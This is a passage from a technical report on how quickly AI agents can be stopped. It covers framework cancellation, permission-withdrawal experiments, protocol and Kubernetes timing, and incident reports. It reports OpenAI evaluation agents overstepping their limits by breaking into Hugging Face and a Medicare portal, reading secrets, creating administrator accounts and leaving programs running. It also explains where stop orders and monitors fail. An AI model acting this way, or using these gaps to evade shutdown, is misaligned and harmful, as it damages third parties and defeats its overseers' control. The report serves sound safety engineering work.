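LangGraph's maintainers merged a partial fix for the faults in single approval requests and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but a request for a general solution was still open when Khan wrote. He also reported a separate LangGraph fault in which a crash at certain moments could make a step repeat its effects. Several other developers reproduced it on different machines, and three proposed code changes would fix it.

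Late effects after cancellation seem to persist in versions newer than those Khan tested. In a later survey of framework controls, Zhan and colleagues list version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK as not stopping blocking tools, and CrewAI 1.15.28 as having no cancel control. Khan had tested CrewAI 1.15.1. The survey does not repeat his tests.

A cancellation that takes effect immediately can still come too late to stop other agents from acting on data they have already received. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule, and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant had started using it. Blocking the schedule at its source let 13 wrong lamp commands through, the same number as doing nothing, because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the whole team prevented all 13 but also shut down the assistant.

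### Six stages of a withdrawn permission

In Khan's basic tests, the framework and the tool run on the same machine. Liu and colleagues study a longer path. An identity server, which issues permissions, sends notice of a withdrawal to one or more receivers. Each receiver passes the notice on to the gateways it serves, and the gateways should then refuse the agent's calls. They divide the path into six stages:

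| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The identity server has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | It has sent the notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has saved the notice, so that it survives a restart |
| C4 | Every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed that it is enforcing the withdrawal |
| C5 | Over a fixed period, the gateways have refused every call on a fixed list, and no effect has happened |

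These stages refine the four facts in Abak's draft. C2 and C3 show that somebody received the order, C4 shows that the gateways applied it, and C5 shows that somebody checked the result. C5 requires inspecting the files and the database directly, because a gateway could report a refusal and still let a call through.

The proof that C3 can't establish completion compares two histories. In both, the identity server records the withdrawal and sends the notice, and the receiver acknowledges and saves it. The receiver then passes the notice to its gateways in the first history but not in the second, where the gateways keep allowing calls. The evidence up to C3 is identical in both, so a rule that uses only this evidence to declare the first withdrawal complete would wrongly declare the second complete too.

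A delay bound would change this conclusion if it covered the last step. For example, if every saved notice were certain to reach the gateways within 20 seconds, and they always applied it at once, a controller could wait 20 seconds after C3 and know that the gateways were enforcing the withdrawal. Without that guarantee, the controller needs confirmation from the gateways.

### The test on 16 machines

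Liu and colleagues built the path with Keycloak 26.7, an open-source identity server, on 16 rented machines in three data-centre zones. Two receivers, A and B, each served four gateways. A file system and a database sat behind the gateways, and separate checks recorded every change to them.

Each block of the experiment had three phases, with 225 calls in each phase:

1. Under normal delivery, the notice reached all eight gateways, and they refused every call.
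2. The researchers then blocked the path from receiver B to its four gateways. B still acknowledged and saved the notice. Its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect, as 56 files and 56 database rows. A's gateways refused the other 113.
3. After the researchers unblocked the path, B's gateways confirmed the withdrawal, and all eight gateways refused every call.

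The experiment ran for 30 blocks, then for 30 more after the whole system was set up again on separately provisioned machines. Every block gave the same numbers. In each run of 30, 3,360 calls got through during the fault phase and none during the other phases.

The design locates the fault well. The normal phase shows that the gateways can enforce a withdrawal, and the recovery phase shows that the blocked path didn't damage them. The failures also match receiver B's gateways exactly, so the fault must lie between B saving the notice and its gateways applying it.

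The test gives no evidence about how often a receiver in a real system fails to pass on a notice, because Liu and colleagues created the fault and chose which calls went to which gateways. The share of calls that got through, 49.78% (112 of 225), depends on that choice. If only 28 of the calls had been behind receiver B, the same fault would have produced 12.4%. Running 60 identical blocks does not make the figure a better estimate of anything outside the experiment, because every block uses the same arrangement.

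#### An acknowledgement that ends the resending

Resending until an acknowledgement arrives, the usual remedy for lost messages, can fail here because a receiver may acknowledge a notice without passing it on. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, receiver B did this. Keycloak correctly recorded the notice as delivered and no longer had it queued, while B's gateway went on to allow all 225 calls.

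In another test, the receiver asked Keycloak for new notices. Receiver B's gateway allowed calls until B asked, and refused all 225 calls made after B had asked and applied the answer. Asking couldn't recover the notice from the earlier test, because Keycloak had already stopped treating it as pending after an acknowledgement from something other than the gateways. For resending to cover the whole path, something has to keep the notice pending until the gateways confirm it.

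Liu and colleagues found the same gap with other software. They replaced their own gateway logic with Open Policy Agent, a separately developed program for access rules, and cut off updates to one of its two copies. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect. In a small workflow with a live model and only two tool calls, one call was refused and the other took effect.

### An agent that reacts to refusals

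Most of these tests replay a fixed list of calls. A real agent uses the answer to each call to choose what to do next, so the answers affect how many calls it makes after its permission is withdrawn. To include this behavior, Liu and colleagues used the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public benchmark of tasks with files and databases. They ran ten tasks twice under each main condition and withdrew the agent's permission after its first call.

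| | Normal delivery | Notice saved but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |
| Runs with effects | 0 | 16 |

Of the 145 effects, 66 were file changes and 79 were database changes. The researchers then restored delivery and did two further runs, in which the gateways refused all eight later calls.

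Under normal delivery, an agent that kept going made about two more calls on average, met refusals and gave up. Under the fault, it met no refusals and made about 19. The agent made the 344 calls when nothing stopped it. The two columns do not cover the same set of calls, and their difference does not mean that the fault made the agent eleven times as active.

The test shows that the gap matters for an agent making its own choices. An open gateway doesn't always lead to harm, since 4 of the 20 runs under the fault changed nothing. The evidence is narrow because the test used one model on one machine, and only 4 of the 60 runs in the experiment completed their task. The results therefore mostly show how an agent behaves when it is failing at its work.

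### Deciding when a withdrawal is complete

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that collects evidence for all six stages. It marks a withdrawal complete only for a fixed list of gateways and calls, and only after a fixed observation period ends. If a gateway allows a forbidden call, the verdict is "violated", and later confirmations can't change it. Otherwise, missing confirmations give "partial enforcement", and missing evidence about effects gives "indeterminate".

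They compared this monitor with two simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that stopped at C3 classified all eight as complete and was wrong on seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's confirmation was wrong on five: in one the observation period was still open, in another the evidence about effects was missing, and in three an effect had already got through. The monitor classified all eight correctly. The same team had written the cases, the expected answers and the monitor, so the comparison is more useful for showing how the rules differ than for testing the monitor.

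A verdict of "complete" covers less than the quiescence certificate that Zhu and Wang propose. The monitor can't rule out calls made after the observation period or through an unlisted gateway. It would also need to be faster in a large system. Checking a verdict for 1,024 gateways took about 7 milliseconds, but saving their confirmations one by one took 3.8 seconds.

### Hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues report two unfavourable results from a simulation of 1,000 gateways, which compared ten ways of distributing a withdrawal. Their preferred method sends each notice directly, lets neighbouring gateways supply missed notices and keeps a publicly readable log. They set limits beforehand, including a maximum of 8.1 messages per gateway.

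| Notices suppressed | Method | Calls wrongly allowed per gateway | Messages per gateway | Within all limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct notice with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 20% | Reading a log every 10 seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 50% | Direct notice with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 | No |
| 50% | Reading a log every 10 seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |

The preferred method allowed far fewer forbidden calls both when 20% of notices were lost and when 50% were. However, its repairs stayed within the message limit by only a tenth of a message at 20% loss, and exceeded it at 50%. Whether an operator would consider that a failure depends on how burdensome extra messages are compared with forbidden calls. The simulation also included a version of Deochake's heartbeat credentials, which missed the limits partly because a permission that expires leaves no record that anyone withdrew it. The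 study's authors wrote simplified models of all ten methods, so the figures don't rank real products.

The other hypothesis was that a risk-based allocation would do better than a uniform one. Liu and colleagues tested it on records of 204 MCPMark runs, which contained 921 successful changes to files or databases. They had required a 30% reduction in both harm and unauthorised effects, but both estimates were slightly worse than under the uniform allocation. For harm, the uncertainty range ran from a clear improvement to a larger deterioration, so the data can't show whether the risk-based allocation helps or hurts.

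## Delays and timeout settings in deployed systems

In the experiments above, the researchers chose when each fault began and ended. Operators of deployed systems do not know this timing in advance and must set timeouts using only past measurements and the guarantees in the software's documentation.

### Networks, clocks and pauses

Network failures vary widely in length. Gill, Jain and Nagappan (2011), in *Understanding Network Failures in Data Centers*, analysed about a year of logs from Microsoft's data centres, where an average of 5.2 devices and 40.8 links failed each day. The median repair took about five minutes, and the longest took a week. Data centres have spare routes, so a failed link need not cause a partition, in which two groups of machines keep running but can't reach each other. The failure rates are too old to describe today's networks, but the range of repair times still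 matters when choosing a timeout. If a controller waits five minutes before replacing a silent agent, about half of such repairs will take longer than that.

Clocks stay within their limits much more reliably. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes a Google database that depends on synchronised clocks. Its machines check the time with dedicated servers every 30 seconds and allow for a drift of 200 microseconds per second in between. Clock uncertainty usually stayed between 1 and 7 milliseconds, and faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks. Within the allowed drift, a 30-second lease lasts at most 30.006 seconds.

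Pauses are harder to limit. Cloud operators move running virtual machines between physical machines, and each move briefly freezes the programs inside. *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) reports pauses as short as 60 milliseconds. A program can also freeze while its language runtime reclaims memory. Because an agent can freeze between checking its lease and acting, a lease check inside the agent still needs a fence at the gateway.

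The least predictable delays come from an agent's own steps. One in a thousand Claude Code turns takes longer than Anthropic's 99.9th percentile, so even that figure is not an upper limit.

### Cancelling a tool call

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard that connects an agent's software (the client) to programs that provide tools (the servers). Some tools run for minutes, so its *Tasks* extension lets a server answer a call immediately with a task number and do the work in the background. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version and became an extension in the July 2026 version.

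The client then polls, asking for the task's status at intervals (5 seconds in the extension's examples). In the example system, the delay between a task finishing and the client learning of it would be about 5 seconds at the usual message speed, and up to 45 seconds if the client's next request and the answer each took 20 seconds. Polling needs only eventual delivery, because a final status is still true however late it arrives.

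The server has to acknowledge a valid cancel request, but the draft text of June 2026 sets no deadline for stopping the work and doesn't require the server to stop it at all. The task's status may stay "working" after the acknowledgement, and may end as "completed" if the work finishes before the server stops it.

The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancel request, and the extension doesn't require it to check again. If a controller's software does this after cancelling B's payment, it no longer has the task number needed to check whether the payment went out. It is safer for the client to keep the number and poll until the task reaches a final status. Even then, "cancelled" is only the server's own report, and Khan found agent frameworks that reported a cancellation while effects could still follow.

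A client can't cancel a task until it has the task number. Under the extension, the server must not send the number until a status request would find the task, so a cancel request sent as soon as the client gets the number can't arrive too early. But if the server takes 20 seconds to send its first answer, the work can run for 20 seconds before the client can cancel it.

Each task can have a lifetime, which resembles a lease but gives much weaker protection. The lifetime starts when the task is created, and the server may change it while the task runs. A task can also have no time limit. When the lifetime ends, the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but the extension doesn't require the server to stop the work. The client may then consider the task unusable, and if it starts the job again, two copies may run at once.

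The lifetime also depends on synchronised clocks, because the client adds it to a creation time that the server supplied. A client whose clock is 10 seconds fast gives up 10 seconds early.

### Cancelling another agent's task

Agent2Agent is a standard that lets agents, including those from different companies, give each other tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes these agents as potentially opaque, and they work together without seeing each other's internal state.

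Version 1.0 has a CancelTask operation, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes in one line as cancelling a task in progress. The operation returns the task's record. Zhu and Wang read the specification as promising an attempt to cancel, with no guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. Agno is a framework that supports the standard, and its *Cancel Agent Task* similarly warns users that the status "canceled" acknowledges the request but doesn't prove that the worker has stopped.

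Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that if an agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates about a cancelled task. The client therefore can't tell from silence whether the agent has stopped or is still working without reporting, even if message delays are bounded.

Agents in one group may also follow different versions of the standard. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the JavaScript toolkit for version 1.0 reached general release on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification was finalized, and that toolkits for other languages are released at different times.

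Neither protocol's cancel operation relies on a timing assumption, because neither guarantees that the work will stop. An operator adds such an assumption by waiting, say, a minute after the acknowledgement and then treating the task as stopped. If the work continues for longer than that, the operator may start a replacement while the original task is still running.

### Kubernetes defaults

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs on a group of machines, called nodes, and replaces programs that fail. Each program runs in a pod. On each node, a supervisor called the kubelet starts and stops the pods. Suppose worker B runs in a pod.

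Kubernetes has a default for each stage between a node's last heartbeat and the removal of its pods. The table lists each default and the Kubernetes version whose documentation states it.

| Setting | Default | Version | What it assumes | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence before Kubernetes marks a node "Unknown" | 50 s | 1.36 | A healthy node is never silent for longer | A healthy node gets no new work |
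| Further wait before it evicts the node's pods | 300 s | 1.36 | The node won't return soon, or a second copy does no harm | Two copies of an agent run at once |
| Time a pod has to exit after a stop signal | 30 s | 1.35 | The program can finish cleanly in that time | The kubelet kills it partway through |
| Time before Kubernetes detaches storage from a pod it can't delete | 6 min | 1.36 | The unhealthy node has stopped writing | The data may be corrupted |

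The 50-second figure comes from Kubernetes' *Node Status*, although one sentence on the same page still gives the timeout as 40 seconds. Kubernetes' *KEP-589* lists 40 seconds as the earlier default, and an issue in Red Hat's tracker links the change to version 1.32. If an operator copies the old number, the monitor will flag healthy nodes as possibly failed more often.

In Kubernetes, a node sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds by renewing a record called a lease. This lease is used only to detect failures, so when it lapses, the pods on the node keep running and can still make tool calls. If a renewal fails, the kubelet tries again after 200 milliseconds and then at growing intervals of up to 7 seconds, so a single lost message does not make the lease lapse.

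These heartbeats cover only the node. To check B itself, a developer can add a liveness probe, a regular test of the program inside the pod. If the probe fails, the kubelet kills and usually restarts the program. Without a liveness probe, Kubernetes treats the program as live by default (*Pod Lifecycle*), so an agent stuck in a tool call can stay stuck.

### From a silent node to a replacement

Suppose the link between B's node and the Kubernetes control plane, the central programs that manage the nodes, fails at noon. The node's last heartbeat came up to 10 seconds earlier. The control plane marks the node "Unknown" at the first check after 50 seconds without a heartbeat. Kubernetes' *Nodes* gives a default of 5 seconds between checks, so the node is marked about 40 to 55 seconds after noon.

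Kubernetes then waits another 300 seconds before it marks B's pod for deletion. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* explains that Kubernetes adds this wait to every pod unless someone sets a different value. If the link recovers during the wait, B's pod stays on its node.

| Time after the link fails | Event |
|---|---|
| 40 to 55 s | Kubernetes marks the node "Unknown" |
| 340 to 355 s | Kubernetes marks B's pod for deletion and can create a replacement |
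| About 6 min | The replacement starts work, if it needs a few seconds to load |
| When the link recovers | The kubelet learns of the deletion and sends B a stop signal |
| Up to 30 s later | The kubelet kills B if it is still running |

An operator who runs B as one of several interchangeable copies gets the replacement at about six minutes, because Kubernetes no longer counts a pod marked for deletion as a working copy, even if nobody has confirmed that it stopped. But while the link is down, the deletion order can't reach the kubelet, and Kubernetes warns that pods may keep running on the cut-off node.

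If the link stays down for an hour, B may run until half a minute after one o'clock. In that case, it works alongside its replacement for about 54 minutes and can make about 6,500 calls during the overlap. Kubernetes sets no limit on this overlap, which can continue for as long as the link is down. If the link never recovers, B can keep working until somebody stops it another way.

The overlap does harm only if B can still reach its AI model and the tool gateway. If the fault cuts the machine off from everything, B stops at its next model call. The dangerous case is a partial partition, in which the node loses contact with the control plane but not with the gateway.

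A gateway lease can close this gap. If the controller stops renewing B's 30-second lease as soon as Kubernetes marks the node "Unknown", the gateway starts refusing B's calls no later than about 85 seconds after noon, more than four minutes before Kubernetes can create a replacement.

### Waiting for proof instead

Kubernetes also has a more cautious option, the StatefulSet, which gives each pod a fixed name and won't create a second pod with a name already in use. If B belongs to a StatefulSet, Kubernetes won't start a replacement until the old pod is gone from its records.

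Waiting avoids duplicate agents without any assumption about message delay, but the wait may never end. According to Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns*, if a node goes down unexpectedly and never returns, its StatefulSet pods stay in the "terminating" state forever. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* lists three ways to end the wait. The node can come back and confirm that it has stopped the pod, a user or the control plane can delete the node's record, or a user can force the pod's deletion.

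A forced deletion removes the pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has stopped. If B is still running, its replacement can start under the same name, and the records show only one of them. For a dead node, Kubernetes offers a label that marks it as out of service and lets the replacements start at once. The documentation tells the operator to check first that the machine is off, so the operator does not have to infer this from the node's silence.

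Kubernetes has a separate timer for storage. If it fails to delete a pod within 6 minutes and the node is unhealthy at that moment, it detaches the pod's storage by force. With the default settings, this happens about 12 minutes after the link fails. If B is still writing files then, they may be corrupted, according to the documentation. An operator can switch this timer off, but then has to release the storage by hand.

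### Many silent nodes at once

When many nodes stop responding at once, the likely cause is the network, and replacing all their agents would be a mistake. Kubernetes therefore slows its evictions. In version 1.34, it normally evicts pods from at most one node every 10 seconds. If at least 55% of the nodes in one zone (a section of a data centre that can fail separately) are unhealthy, it slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops evicting altogether if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer.

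In a single-zone cluster of 200 nodes, if 40 nodes stop reporting, Kubernetes acts on the last one about six and a half minutes after the first. If 120 stop reporting, the gap is more than three hours.

When every node in every zone looks unhealthy, Kubernetes treats this as a lost connection at the control plane and evicts nothing. If the machines really have failed, nothing replaces their agents until some nodes recover or a person steps in. Most agent operators should prefer that mistake to evicting agents that are still running, which would start a second copy of every agent.

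Operators of slow networks can change the settings. *Nodes cluster worker latency profiles*, for OKD, the open-source version of Red Hat's Kubernetes product, describes a preset in which each node reports once a minute. With this preset, OKD waits 5 minutes before marking a silent node unhealthy and 1 more minute before evicting its pods. The total of 6 minutes is close to the standard 5 minutes and 50 seconds, but short outages are handled differently. After two minutes of silence, standard Kubernetes has already stopped placing new work on the node, while OKD with this preset still treats it as healthy.

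### Stopping an agent on purpose

A controller can also delete B's pod deliberately. If the node is reachable, the kubelet sends B a stop signal, waits up to 30 seconds, and then kills whatever is still running in the pod.

Kubernetes gives a pod 30 seconds to shut down by default. The median Claude Code turn takes longer than that, so an agent that tries to finish its current turn will often run out of time. A developer can lengthen this grace period or give the pod a clean-up command, for example to switch a firewall back on. The kubelet runs the command before it sends the termination signal, and the command must finish within the same grace period, apart from a single 2-second extension.

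The wait can also last longer than 30 seconds, because a kubelet that restarts while waiting begins again with the full period. A restart at second 25 would give B until second 55, plus however long the restart took.

### Claims of quarantine in hardware

A device outside B's software could isolate the machine even when the control plane can't reach it. NVIDIA claims that its Open Agent Safety Platform can do this from separate hardware when an agent tries to leave its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim based on a company press release from September 2026.

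If a vendor's press release promises quarantine within milliseconds, a buyer still needs to know which event starts the clock, which event stops it, and how long the slowest cases take under load. A time measured from when the hardware detects an escape excludes any delay before detection. The buyer also needs to know what triggers the quarantine. If agent B deletes the wrong files through a tool it is allowed to use, it never tries to leave the sandbox, so a quarantine triggered only by escapes won't begin.

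### Timing duties in automated trading

Trading programs in stock and futures markets have long interacted faster than people can follow. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have monitoring systems that generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

An agent as fast as B makes 10 calls in five seconds. OpenAI's target for its own agents is an alert within 30 minutes of a flagged concern, which is enough time for 3,600 calls. The regulation's five-second limit covers only the alert. For the response, the regulation requires a process for acting as soon as possible but sets no time limit. The five-second limit is also a legal duty rather than a property of the network, so an alert can still take 20 seconds, though the firm would then have broken the rule.

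The same regulation requires a kill functionality that lets a firm, in an emergency, immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The regulation sets no time limit for "immediately" either, and another trader may accept an order before the cancellation reaches the venue.

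A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders on request when the firm is technically unable to cancel them itself.

Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, under which the exchange withdraws a firm's open orders when it loses its connection to that firm. The firm does not need to send a message, so this works like a lease that the gateway holds. As with a lease, a brief network fault can trigger it and cancel orders the firm wanted to keep. The protection may also be partial. The Chicago exchange operator CME, for example, leaves in place orders that a firm has marked to stand until cancelled.

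The trading venue is the most useful feature to copy, because every order has to pass through it before a trade can happen. It can therefore refuse new orders and withdraw waiting ones without any help from the trading program. A tool gateway gives a controller the same control over agents' tool calls, provided that no agent has another route to the outside. Tool calls also need an equivalent of the duty to link each order to an algorithm and a person, because a controller can't selectively stop B's sub-agents if the gateway doesn't record which calls are theirs.

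Other features depend on how markets work. An order at an exchange is known to be either executed or not, and withdrawing it before execution prevents the trade. By contrast, an agent's deletion takes effect as soon as the file system accepts it, and an email it has scheduled may be with a provider that offers no way to cancel it. A trading firm also deals with a limited number of venues under the same regulation, whereas one agent may use dozens of services that share no rules.

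Even in markets, withdrawing all orders can do harm. A firm may have bought shares and placed a second order to protect itself against a fall in their price. If a lost connection cancels the second order, the firm still owns the shares but loses that protection, much like a system left exposed when an agent's lease runs out while the firewall is off.

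## Incident reports on late detection and mistaken health checks

An order to cancel or stop helps only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided to act. Reports on three incidents from 2025 and 2026 give enough times to separate these stages, at least partly. In one, an Amazon outage that involved no AI agents, automatic checks took healthy machines out of service. In the other two, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems.

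### Healthy servers without leases

On October 19 and 20, 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a check that had gone out of date.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Several copies of one program keep its network address records current. One copy checked that its update was newer than the last one applied, but was then delayed for an unusually long time. Meanwhile, a second copy wrote a newer update, which the first copy then overwrote with its older one. The second copy's clean-up routine then deleted the older update, leaving DynamoDB with no address. An agent that checks its lease, pauses and then makes a payment has the same fault. A fence on the address records that refused any update older than the current one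 would have prevented the overwrite.

The missing address then disrupted AWS's management of its physical servers. Management software holds a lease on each server and renews it by completing a check every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed, and leases began to run out over the next two and a half hours. The servers were healthy, and customers' programs on them kept running. But AWS starts nothing new on a server without a lease, so customers who asked for new machines got errors.

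The mildest response that Hayashibara and colleagues suggest is to give a suspect no new work. This does little harm when the suspect is a single server, but it can cause an outage when a monitor wrongly suspects many servers at once.

DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, and all the servers without leases needed new ones. The queue was so long that requests expired before the management software could finish them, and the retries added more work. As an illustration, if the software handled 10 requests a second and each expired after a minute, any request with more than 600 ahead of it would expire before its turn. AWS had no procedure for this. At 4:14 AM, after trying other remedies, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the software, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease. A controller of AI agents could face the same rush after an outage, when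 all its agents ask for renewals at once.

### Health checks that ran too early

AWS could launch machines again, but it had a backlog of network settings to send them. A load balancer spreads incoming connections over several machines, and a separate system checks those machines regularly and removes any that fail. This system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy.

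The health check results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing working capacity and putting it back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. From 7:04 AM, failed checks also led to the termination of machines that ran part of Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. Launches of new machines were still impaired, so Lambda lacked enough capacity until 11:27 AM.

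Engineers stopped the false removals at 9:36 AM by turning off automatic failover, which returned all healthy capacity to service. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, much as Kubernetes slows evictions when many nodes stop reporting.

| Problem (times in PDT) | Start | Detection | Corrective action | Effective end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB has no address | 11:48 PM | Cause found by 12:38 AM; first alert not given | Temporary fixes by 1:15 AM | 2:25 AM, when AWS restored the address |
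| Servers can't get new leases | 2:25 AM | Not given | 4:14 AM | 5:28 AM |
| Health checks remove working capacity | 5:30 AM | 6:52 AM | 9:36 AM | 9:36 AM or 2:09 PM |

AWS gives the times of actions but not of the decisions behind them. The last row has two end times because AWS says the 9:36 AM change resolved the connection errors, but also says the errors as a whole ended at 2:09 PM, when it turned automatic failover back on.

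The health-check problem went unnoticed for 82 minutes, and engineers switched off the failover 164 minutes after that. The checks gave false results because the network settings arrived late, after the checks had begun. The first repair also took effect late for some customers, who could not connect for up to 15 minutes after AWS restored DynamoDB's address, until their saved copies of the old record expired.

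### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published most of the known times of these events that August in its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in a little over five days, or about nine a minute. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

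| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that they don't need to stop the run |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes the agents' package repository offline and revokes their credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face production server |
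| July 12, early | Many of the agents' runs end at once |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about later activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the active evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks all new runs of the evaluation |

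#### What ended the attack

OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. METR could not find out why so many runs ended early on July 12. Hugging Face then blocked the remaining agents at its own network, which it could do without the agents' cooperation and without knowing who ran them. Three days later, Hugging Face still did not know which model the agents had used.

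Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the incident earlier that week, but did not give the day or hour. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The start of the intrusion is also uncertain. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* relays a later account by Hugging Face, in which the agents acted first at 02:28 on July 9 and last at 14:14 on July 13. The intrusion lasted four and a half days by those times, but 46 hours if counted from the first command in OpenAI's timeline.

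OpenAI identified its own role more than a week after that first command. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

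#### The stop order of July 19

The runs that OpenAI stopped on July 19 were later ones. OpenAI first acted to stop them five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as stored credentials, from OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. OpenAI's present targets add up to an hour, so under them staff should have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

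OpenAI does not say when it decided to stop the runs or when the last one ended. The agents' administrator account stayed in place until 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after staff began stopping the runs. In the first hours of that day, staff also ended six programs that the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Stopping only the agents would have left all these accounts and programs available for use.

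Shutting down the models took even longer. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all work with the family of models behind most of the attack had stopped. It then found another, little-used version, which it shut down on July 29. An inventory of models can omit one that is still running, just as a list of agents can omit a new sub-agent.

#### Earlier warnings

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the people who investigated it chose to let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

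An earlier stop might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted the work on July 5, removed the weaknesses it had found and resumed two days later. The repairs were incomplete, and agents reached the public internet again just after midnight on July 8.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate itself, after the event, and staff who receive an alert can still decide to do nothing, as they did in June.

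METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response, so METR did not check how quickly OpenAI acted. OpenAI also chose the period investigated and could remove non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a follow-up letter that six days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had picked was no substitute for publishing the evidence.

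### The Medicare portal

The third case began on June 18, 2026, US time (June 19 in Australia). OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent failed to get restricted data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It opened non-public files, which included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

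The most detailed timeline comes from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament on November 23. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from the Australian Computer Society, sets out the sequence:

| Time (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 AM | The agent enters the portal | |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | About 54 days |
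| September 10, 2:42 AM | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | Just under 83 days |
| September 11, 2:12 PM | The agency's security staff see the email | About 84 days |
| September 14 | They begin checking whether the weakness is real | About 87 days |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to August 11 and counts 84 days between the break-in and the notification. That count is a day too long because it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email.

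ACS gives no separate time for the end of the agent's run. OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident, so no alert led to a decision to stop this agent. The Australian government didn't notice the break-in either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why the government's systems hadn't detected it.

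OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the agency, a delay OpenAI attributed to validating and investigating the facts. It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on news reports and OpenAI's own account.

The email went to a public inbox for security tips. Staff checked the inbox once a day but did not see the email until 35 and a half hours after it arrived. A stop order is delayed in the same way when it has been delivered but B's runtime has not yet checked for it. The Prime Minister's office heard of the incident more than a week after staff saw the email.

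### Detection time and delivery time

The table compares the delays in the three incidents with the minute that a slow stop order takes to reach sub-agent D in the example system.

| Interval | Length | Multiple of a one-minute delivery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS health checks, from the first errors to detection | 82 min | 82 |
| AWS health checks, from detection to switching off the failover | 164 min | 164 |
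| OpenAI on July 19, from the alert to the first action to stop runs | 334 min | 334 |
| First command on a Hugging Face server to OpenAI's attribution | More than 8 days | About 12,000 or more |
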